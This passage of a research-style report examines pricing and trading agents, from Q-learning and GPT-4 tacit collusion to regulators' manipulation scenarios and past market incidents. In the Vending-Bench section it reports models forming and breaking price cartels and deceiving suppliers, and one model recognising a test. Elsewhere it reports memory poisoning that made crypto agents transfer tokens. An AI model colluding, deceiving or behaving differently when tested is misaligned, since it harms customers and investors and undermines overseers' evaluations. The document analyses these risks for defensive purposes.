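The routes probably need different remedies. An agent that kept exploring would rediscover aggressive trading, which should weaken the biased route. Better learning might not weaken the price-trigger route, because that route depends on agents learning accurately what happens after a deviation.

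### From collusion to manipulation

Goldstein treats manipulation as a separate problem from collusion. The agents in the collusion experiments trade too little, whereas manipulators trade to create a false price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's second paper studies this with agents that can plan. These agents can anticipate how the market will develop, as well as react to past outcomes like a basic Q-learning agent. When a share's true value rose, they bought together and pushed the price above the new value. Trend-following investors then bought too. The agents then sold, and the price fell back in what Goldstein's 2026 slides call a "crash-like reversal".

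Suppose good news raises the value of Tarn Instruments from 40p a share to 44p, and planning agents at other firms push the price to 50p. An investor who follows the rise and buys at 49p loses 5p a share when the price returns to 44p. The brokerage could be that investor, because of the loop between posts and purchases that its team found with STPA. Agents at other firms could learn to profit from that loop without any information about the brokerage.

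According to Goldstein, collusion mainly threatens liquidity and the accuracy of prices, while manipulation also makes prices more volatile and fragile. The simulated agents did both without communicating and without anyone intending it. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, so Goldstein suggests they may need a different approach to algorithms.

Goldstein also argues that we can learn more about real markets from these experiments than from experiments with people, because AI agents "do not know the difference" between the laboratory and the field. That is fair for Q-learning, since the agent's table has no entry for whether it is in an experiment. But the simulated market can still differ from a real one. A strategy that profits from simulated trend followers may fail against real ones, who can change their behaviour after a few losses.

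### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each run, two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written to itself. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a machine.

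The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit, using two versions of the prompt, neither of which mentioned collusion. One included an instruction not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times.

Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first. With the second, each firm earned an average of about 28.6 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly, which gives a profit index of about 0.55.

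Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. In some of their notes, the agents had warned against starting a price war. The researchers went back to early rounds of the completed runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning of this kind and let it choose a price again. On average, it charged 0.039 more, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing the notes with a recommendation to undercut lowered the price by 0.038. The agents' notes therefore had a small effect on their prices.

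The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. If the rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous round, an agent charged only about 0.01 less with the first instructions and about 0.002 less with the second. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but such a scheme would be very mild, and an agent that loosely copied its rival would produce the same pattern. Concern about price wars may have kept prices high even though the agents hardly ever fought one.

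The effect has outlasted GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first instructions. Average profit was 27.19, so

$$\Delta = \frac{27.19 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.43.$$

This is well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result but still far from competition.

Agents can also collude without directly setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. Someone monitoring only prices might miss that division.

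### Bubbles among language-model traders

Language models can also distort prices without colluding. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran simulated share markets with agents based on 14 models. Most markets had 20 agents on the same model, while mixed markets had 12 agents on each of two models. Every agent was told to maximise its own earnings. Each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds after three practice rounds.

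The share's true value stayed at 14 throughout. Each round, it paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and the agents knew these odds. Cash earned 5% interest, so the average dividend of 0.7 made the share worth $0.7/0.05 = 14$. The experimenters bought back all the shares at a fixed price at the end. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured by root mean squared error.

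| Model used by all 20 agents | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

The newer Llama and Gemini models did far better than their predecessors. All of these models are now old, so the table is more useful for showing how much models can differ than for choosing one.

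The agents' forecasts help explain the bubbles. After a 10% price rise, agents' expected return over the next ten rounds was about six percentage points higher than it otherwise would have been. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. When the price was above 14, agents more often wrote in their notes that the share was overvalued and that they planned to sell it to someone else later.

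Ouyang and Sui found that bubbles were larger when they encouraged every agent to follow trends, and smaller when they told every agent to focus on the share's true value. They suggest that regulators could require instructions to focus on true value.

The experiment changed every agent in the market at once, so a firm that changed only its own agents might achieve much less. The mixed markets give some idea of what happens when only half the agents behave sensibly. Pairing DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o Mini produced far smaller errors than GPT-4o Mini alone, but some other pairs did about as badly as the worse of their two models.

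### Cartels in a simulated business

The agents in the pricing experiments could not talk to one another, but those in a test run by the safety-testing company Andon Labs can. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. In a July 2026 test, the models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). One version of the instructions, quoted on the summary page *Andon Labs*, threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

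| Test in 2026 | Competing models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then broke it |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion in four games |

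The February result comes from Inc., and the June result from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Reece (2026) reports that in July, when the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15. As soon as they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

The models in these cartels made explicit written agreements, which are the evidence competition authorities already look for, whereas the collusion in Fish and colleagues' experiment was tacit. The July case also shows that an agreement between agents can collapse at once if breaking it is profitable.

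The results don't show a steady trend from one model to the next. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in the four September games, though all three models deceived their suppliers. This is also limited evidence, because a group that colluded in 40% of games would show no collusion in four games about 13% of the time.

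A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has since recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes the benchmark, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and it placed only small orders. Goldstein's point that AI agents can't tell a laboratory from a market therefore doesn't extend to language models.

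### How far the results carry over to real markets

The main practical argument against the early results was training time. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour stabilised. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, but about ten days at one a second. A firm could also train its agents in a simulation first, if the simulation were accurate enough. Language models avoid most of this problem because they have already been trained, and Fish and colleagues saw high prices within 300 rounds.

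According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Q-learning faces a further barrier because competitors may be able to exploit the agents. Language models may have the same weakness. When Fish and colleagues gave each firm a different version of the instructions, the agent told about the benefits of lower prices earned more than its rival. A firm might therefore switch to the more competitive wording. Even so, both agents in this test charged more than the competitive price.

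Most of the pricing experiments had only two competitors, and collusion gets harder as the number grows. Calvano and colleagues' index fell from about 0.85 with two agents to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Even 0.56 is a lot of collusion, but it may not persist among the thousands of traders in a large company's shares. A thinly traded share like Tarn is a more plausible setting, because only a few firms may be active in it on a given day.

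Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated markets also leave out much of what happens in real ones. Prices remained above the competitive level when they added random changes in demand and gave one firm a better product, but they didn't test whether a new firm could enter and undercut the existing ones. Ouyang and Sui point out that commercial trading systems often use reinforcement learning or specially trained models, so results from agents controlled only by instructions may not apply to them.

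The results are harder to generalise because they depend on how the instructions are worded. In an auction experiment, Fish and colleagues told some GPT-4 bidders that lower bids mean lower payments and others that higher bids win more often. The first group earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, and the second only 0.6%. Someone who had tried only the second wording would have concluded that the bidders hardly colluded.

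For a regulator, though, this sensitivity to wording is part of the problem, because it is hard to predict which wording is safe and a merchant could choose the wrong one in good faith. In theory, an agent that cares less about the future has less reason to fear retaliation. Fish and colleagues therefore told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The index barely changed, from about 0.55 to 0.52, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

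The hardest criticism to answer is that some high prices may reflect failed learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji accept this for noisy markets. Calvano and colleagues have a good reply, because when they forced one agent to cut its price, the other responded. The language-model experiment is less clear. GPT-4 reliably found the best price when it had no competitor, so it could learn from sales data, but that doesn't show it would notice a profitable chance to undercut a rival. In some runs it charged more than a monopolist would, which is too high to maximize profit even for a cartel.

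Customers pay too much whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what to expect from better models. They should make fewer mistakes but may be just as good at avoiding price wars. GPT-5.2's lower index fits the idea that GPT-4's prices were partly a mistake, though one comparison isn't enough to confirm it.

### The experiments beside the brokerage's scenarios

Several mechanisms the brokerage imagined occur in simulation. Ouyang and Sui's markets contain a similar feedback loop between rising prices and new purchases. Huang's example of several AIs manipulating a market resembles what Dou, Goldstein and Ji's planning agents learned to do.

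The experiments also produced harms that are missing from the brokerage's list. Nearly all of the list's market scenarios begin with an order that the firm should not have placed. Colluding speculators harm investors by withholding orders, so a compliance agent that checks each proposed order has nothing to reject. STPA includes a check for commands that are missing when needed, but the team applied it to its own clients' portfolios and not to the accuracy of market prices.

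The false-post scenario also depends on a lie, whereas planning agents can start from a genuine rise in a company's value. In that case, better checks on sources would not protect the brokerage from buying at the peak price, but the daily limit on purchases would still reduce its losses.

The brokerage had also assumed that the main danger in what its agents read was text from strangers. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that it should examine its own instructions just as closely. It could test its trading agent in a simulated market for a thinly traded share, alongside a copy of that agent and agents using two other models, and repeat the test with several innocent wordings of the profit target. If the profit index were near 0 with one wording and 0.5 with another, the firm would have found a problem in its own instructions, which filtering incoming posts could not fix.

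## Market manipulation scenarios compared with real markets

Financial regulators have also written scenarios about trading agents. Three of these have publication dates, so readers can check whether each came before or after the real events it resembles.

### What the regulators imagined

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole. Its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* describes a scenario in which trading systems learn that they can profit from periods of market stress, and then act to make stress more likely.

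Some invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose a system holds contracts that pay out when prices swing sharply. It earns £1 million in a calm month and £20 million in a month with a crisis. Heavy selling would cost it £500,000 and raise the chance of a crisis that month from 1% to 6%. On average, the selling gains it

$$0.05 \times (£20\text{m} - £1\text{m}) - £0.5\text{m} = £450{,}000.$$

Selling would lose the system money in most months but leave it better off over time. For this to happen, the system must be large enough to affect the chance of a crisis and must discover that selling is profitable in the long run. If a crisis comes once in a hundred months, an agent that learns only from its own trading has almost no examples to learn from. It could learn faster in a simulation, or from small disturbances such as a sudden fall in one thinly traded share. An agent that plans ahead might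 also reach the same conclusion by reasoning.

The committee added that similar models could lead firms to take similar positions, and that collusion or other manipulation might emerge without a human manager intending it or knowing about it. It did not estimate how likely these outcomes were.

The AFM, which supervises financial markets in the Netherlands, published a longer set of scenarios a year later in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). In one, a self-learning algorithm discovers spoofing, which means placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. The AFM writes that the model doesn't assess whether this is misleading and "merely learns that it works". Suppose an agent has to sell 50,000 Tarn shares and its owner judges it by the average price it gets. It places orders to buy 500,000 shares at just under the market price. Other traders take these orders for real demand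 and raise their own bids from 40p to 41p. The agent sells to them for an extra £500 and cancels its buy orders.

The AFM also describes tacit collusion, which agents in laboratory markets have already learned, and false information that reaches many trading systems at once. In another of its scenarios, an algorithm recognises the pattern of a large investor's purchases and buys ahead of them. This scenario is relevant to the brokerage because its daily limit makes its purchases easy to predict. If it wants £30,000 of Tarn shares, it has to buy £6,000 a day for five days, and an algorithm that spots the pattern on the second day can push up the price of the rest.

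The June 2026 warning is closest to the case of the forty brokerages. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that agents could amplify swings in a stressed market if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She added in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that the danger is greater if the agents' objectives have drifted from their original goals. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading.

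The Bank had begun testing this scenario before she spoke. In April 2026, it told members of parliament that it was running simulations of herding and rejected their claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). One of its projects, Logos, has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

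### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each minute, the program offered contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

This rule's weakness is that volume can rise because traders are panicking. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program would sell 900. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, even though there were no more real buyers.

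Something like this happened in the 2010 flash crash. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2.41pm and 2.44pm they sold about 2,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program responded to the rise in volume by selling faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at $1 trillion.

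None of this required the selling program to learn or plan, and the fund manager was trying to protect an investment rather than manipulate anyone. The event still closely resembles Breeden's scenario, because many programs reacted to falling prices in the same way and made the fall worse.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the regulators' account unconvincing. In 2015, American authorities added another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis and keep moving them so that nobody would accept them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His part in the crash is harder to establish because, by the authorities' own timeline, he switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall.

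Sarao used the tactic that the AFM fears an algorithm might learn, and other traders saw the same kind of misleading orders as they would in the AFM's scenario. But Sarao chose the tactic himself and had the program adapted to carry it out, while in the scenario the algorithm finds the tactic without anyone asking for it.

### False news that moved the whole market

The forged Emulex press release of 2000 affected one company, but false news can also move the whole market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and recovered it almost as quickly once the Associated Press denied the story.

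Some trading firms already had programs that scanned news and social media for alarming words and sold when they found them. These programs probably account for much of the speed, although people were selling too and nobody has established how much each contributed. The programs sorted words into good and bad news but, unlike the brokerage's agents, had no planning or memory.

A similar case in April 2025 began when an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to the AFM, the S&P 500 went from being down 4.7% to being up 3.4% within minutes, before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM uses this as its main example of trading models reacting together to unverified information. That may be right, but the AFM doesn't say how much of the buying came from algorithms. The television channel CNBC also broadcast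 the claim, so people helped to spread it and traders had a more reputable source than the X account.

After writing the false-post scenario, the brokerage capped the score for any claim found only in public posts. The cap would probably have helped with the X account, at least until CNBC repeated the story. It might have failed in 2013, because a research agent could reasonably treat a post from the Associated Press account as a report from a news agency. A short delay before trading would have worked better, since the denial came within minutes.

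### Petrol and rents

There is also evidence of collusion by pricing software outside financial markets. In a 2020 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and her colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted adaptive pricing software. If the software had just been better at judging demand, a single adopter should have gained too. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that needed time to learn not to undercut each other.

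This is the best evidence from a real market that algorithms can learn to collude, but it is indirect. No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as changing them more often. They also couldn't inspect the programs.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data about their rents and that the software used this data to steer all of them towards higher rents. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government alleged that RealPage pressed them to accept. In November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing, the company agreed to a settlement that limits its use of such data.

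The petrol and rent cases both involve software and higher prices, but the mechanisms differ. The petrol stations' programs seem to have learned from one another's prices. In the government's account of RealPage, landlords shared information through a common supplier, an old method of collusion now carried out with software. A brokerage worried about both risks would test how its trading agent behaves alongside others and ask what its model supplier does with the firm's data.

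### Bots in cryptocurrency markets

Prosecutors have had the most success against trading bots in cryptocurrency. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston charged 18 people and companies over schemes to make little-known tokens look popular. Several defendants were so-called market makers, which sold fake trading activity to the tokens' creators. Their bots traded between accounts that the same people controlled, a practice called wash trading, so that outsiders would see a busy market and buy. To collect evidence, the FBI created its own token and let some of the firms offer to manipulate it.

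Gotbit's founder and another firm, CLS Global, pleaded guilty in 2025. The bots were ordinary scripts that followed instructions, and the human defendants knew what the bots were for. These cases only loosely match the AFM's concern about false signals, because wash trades and spoof orders mislead people by different means.

Agents built on language models trade cryptocurrency, and the AFM describes research in which attackers planted instructions in the long-term memory of such agents. The agents could then transfer tokens without authorisation. This closely resembles the memory poisoning on OWASP's list, but researchers did it to demonstrate a weakness, and the harm was theft rather than a false market price.

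### Scenarios and events side by side

The table uses the match levels from the comparison with incident records to describe how each event moved the market or raised prices. The last column shows which part of the regulators' scenario was missing.

| Scenario | Event | Software involved | Match level | Missing from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system learns to profit from crises (Bank of England, April 2025) | None on record | – | None | – |
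| Agents act alike under stress (Breeden, June 2026) | Crash of May 2010 | A selling program with a fixed rule, and high-frequency trading programs | Mechanism and consequence | AI agents |
| False information reaches many systems (AFM, April 2026) | Associated Press post, 2013 | Programs that scanned for words, alongside human traders | Mechanism and consequence | Agents that plan |
| | Tariff post, April 2025 | Trading models and human traders, in unknown shares | Mechanism and consequence | Proof that agents took part |
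| An algorithm learns to spoof (AFM, April 2026) | Sarao's trading, charged in 2015 | A program adapted to his instructions | Mechanism and consequence | Software that finds the tactic itself |
| | Cryptocurrency bots, charged in 2024 | Scripts | Category | Learning, and the use of false orders |
| Algorithms learn to collude (AFM, April 2026) | German petrol stations, from 2017 | Adaptive pricing software | Mechanism | Harm to investors |
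| | RealPage, sued in 2024 | Software that recommends rents | Category | Learning without shared data |

These results depend on what counts as a match. If a match also required an AI agent that plans its own steps, no event in the table would qualify. The regulators' scenarios describe such agents disturbing markets in familiar ways, and the documented events are evidence only that markets can be disturbed in those ways.

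Regulators appear to have recorded no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent built on a language model manipulated a regulated market or caused a crash. In April 2026, the AFM still described autonomous agents across the trading process as hypothetical. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, mentions recent incidents that show how hard it is to control agents and their interactions. It links these incidents to cyber attacks and operational failures rather than manipulated prices.

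The OECD's incident monitor also classes the warnings as hazards. *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* covers the committee's scenario, and *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* covers Breeden's speech. Both entries include an AI-generated explanation that no harm has occurred yet. The classification is correct, but both warnings came from the same institution, so a count of entries would include two hazards from one source.

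A database that accepts reports unchecked could make a worse error and record a crash that probably never happened. CallSphere's *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, a post on a software vendor's blog, describes a $500 million crash in March 2026 that regulators' later publications do not support. The post also describes a 2.3% fall in the S&P 500, which would have erased more than $1 trillion.

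### Which came first

For every match in the table, the event came before the scenario. The AFM acknowledges this by printing the tariff post beside its warning about shared sources of information. The Bank of England's committee published its concerns about similar trading models on 9 April 2025, only two days after the tariff post, but even these hardly count as a prediction. An earlier speech comes slightly closer to being one.

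In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, discussed how AI trading could threaten financial stability. The committee later cited the speech (Hall, 2024) for the idea that a market full of autonomous AI traders might absorb information faster but cope less well with shocks. The tariff post came eleven months after the speech. Nobody knows how much AI contributed to the swing, so it supports Hall's argument only as an example of the kind of event he described.

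Writers outside the regulators did better at anticipating collusion. In their 2016 book *Virtual Competition*, the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described pricing algorithms that learn to avoid competition without any agreement, and competitors who rely on the same supplier's algorithm. The first scenario came before adaptive pricing spread among German petrol stations in 2017, and it describes the same mechanism. The second resembles the RealPage case, but the book came before only the lawsuit, since RealPage was already selling its software.

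A brokerage that had studied the 2013 tweet would still have been better prepared in April 2025. But as with the supply chain attacks, a simple baseline prediction that agents will repeat what trading programs have already done would match the same events at the same levels. The regulators add the possibility that software will discover manipulation by itself. So far, the evidence for that comes from simulations and, less directly, from the German petrol market.

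Of the three scenarios, the committee's crisis scenario has the least evidence behind it, and it has no close precedent. It is also the most interesting, because a confirmed case would show that the Bank's method had predicted something new instead of describing the past.

### What the silence means

Regulators may have no cases because few agents trade by themselves, because safeguards work, or because nobody has noticed the manipulation. The first explanation has the strongest evidence. The AFM found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and that humans usually had to approve trades. Breeden similarly cited evidence that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

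In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The figures cover every kind of financial work, so the share of firms whose agents trade freely may be smaller still. They also leave out private investors, such as those who let agents trade for them on Robinhood. The rarity of agents that trade freely therefore helps explain the lack of reported cases so far, but it will be a weaker explanation if another year passes without any.

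Prevention probably plays some part. The AFM points out that agents can't connect directly to an exchange, because brokers and trading venues control access. European rules require firms to test their trading algorithms, and American exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares after the 2010 crash. Confirming that prevention works would require figures on blocked attempts, as it would for OWASP's low count of prompt injections. Regulators could ask firms how many of the orders they blocked came from agents, and why they blocked each one.

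Weak detection matters more for some harms than for others. People would notice a crash that wiped out a trillion dollars, even if its cause was unclear, so the lack of reports is good evidence that agents haven't caused one. It is poor evidence that agents aren't colluding, because collusion can look like slightly high prices for years.

A short calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose $N$ agents trade for a year, each has a small chance $\lambda$ of manipulating the market, and a share $d$ of the cases comes to light. If cases are independent, the chance that regulators record none is about $e^{-N\lambda d}$. This falls to 5% when $N\lambda d = 3$, so a year without a recorded case gives an upper limit of roughly

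$$\lambda < \frac{3}{Nd}.$$

An absence of reported cases is reassuring if detection is perfect, but means very little if only one case in twenty comes to light. With 1,000 agents, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 1,000 under perfect detection, but 60 in 1,000, or about one agent in 17, under the weaker detection.

Past cases suggest that detection is slow as well as incomplete. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the American regulators' final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The regulators charged Sarao nearly five years after the crash. The petrol study appeared three years after the software spread, and was possible only because German stations have to report every price change to a public authority. If an agent learned to spoof in the summer of 2026, a regulator working at the pace of the Sarao case would bring charges in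 2031.

Agents could slow investigations. The AFM warns that algorithms may hide patterns by varying their timing, adapting to monitoring or spreading their orders across several exchanges. It also expects that explaining why a system placed a particular order will become harder. European firms have to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but not whether that algorithm runs on a language model. Spoofing by an agent could therefore appear in official statistics as ordinary spoofing, with nothing to show that the AFM's scenario had occurred.

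Hall seems aware of these limits. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, and that part of its job was to ask whether it had missed a new risk (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder for investors to find a buyer or seller (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning was about what might happen, so it is compatible with his earlier statement about the risks the Bank could see.

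To make its own part of the record easier to check, the brokerage could keep the version of the model, the instructions in force, the notes the trading agent had read and the time of any cancellation for each order. It should also count how often the agent places a large order on one side of the market, trades on the other and then cancels the large order. The compliance agent would approve every step of this pattern because it judges each proposed order separately and never sees a cancellation. A trader who did the same by hand would attract the compliance officer's attention within days.
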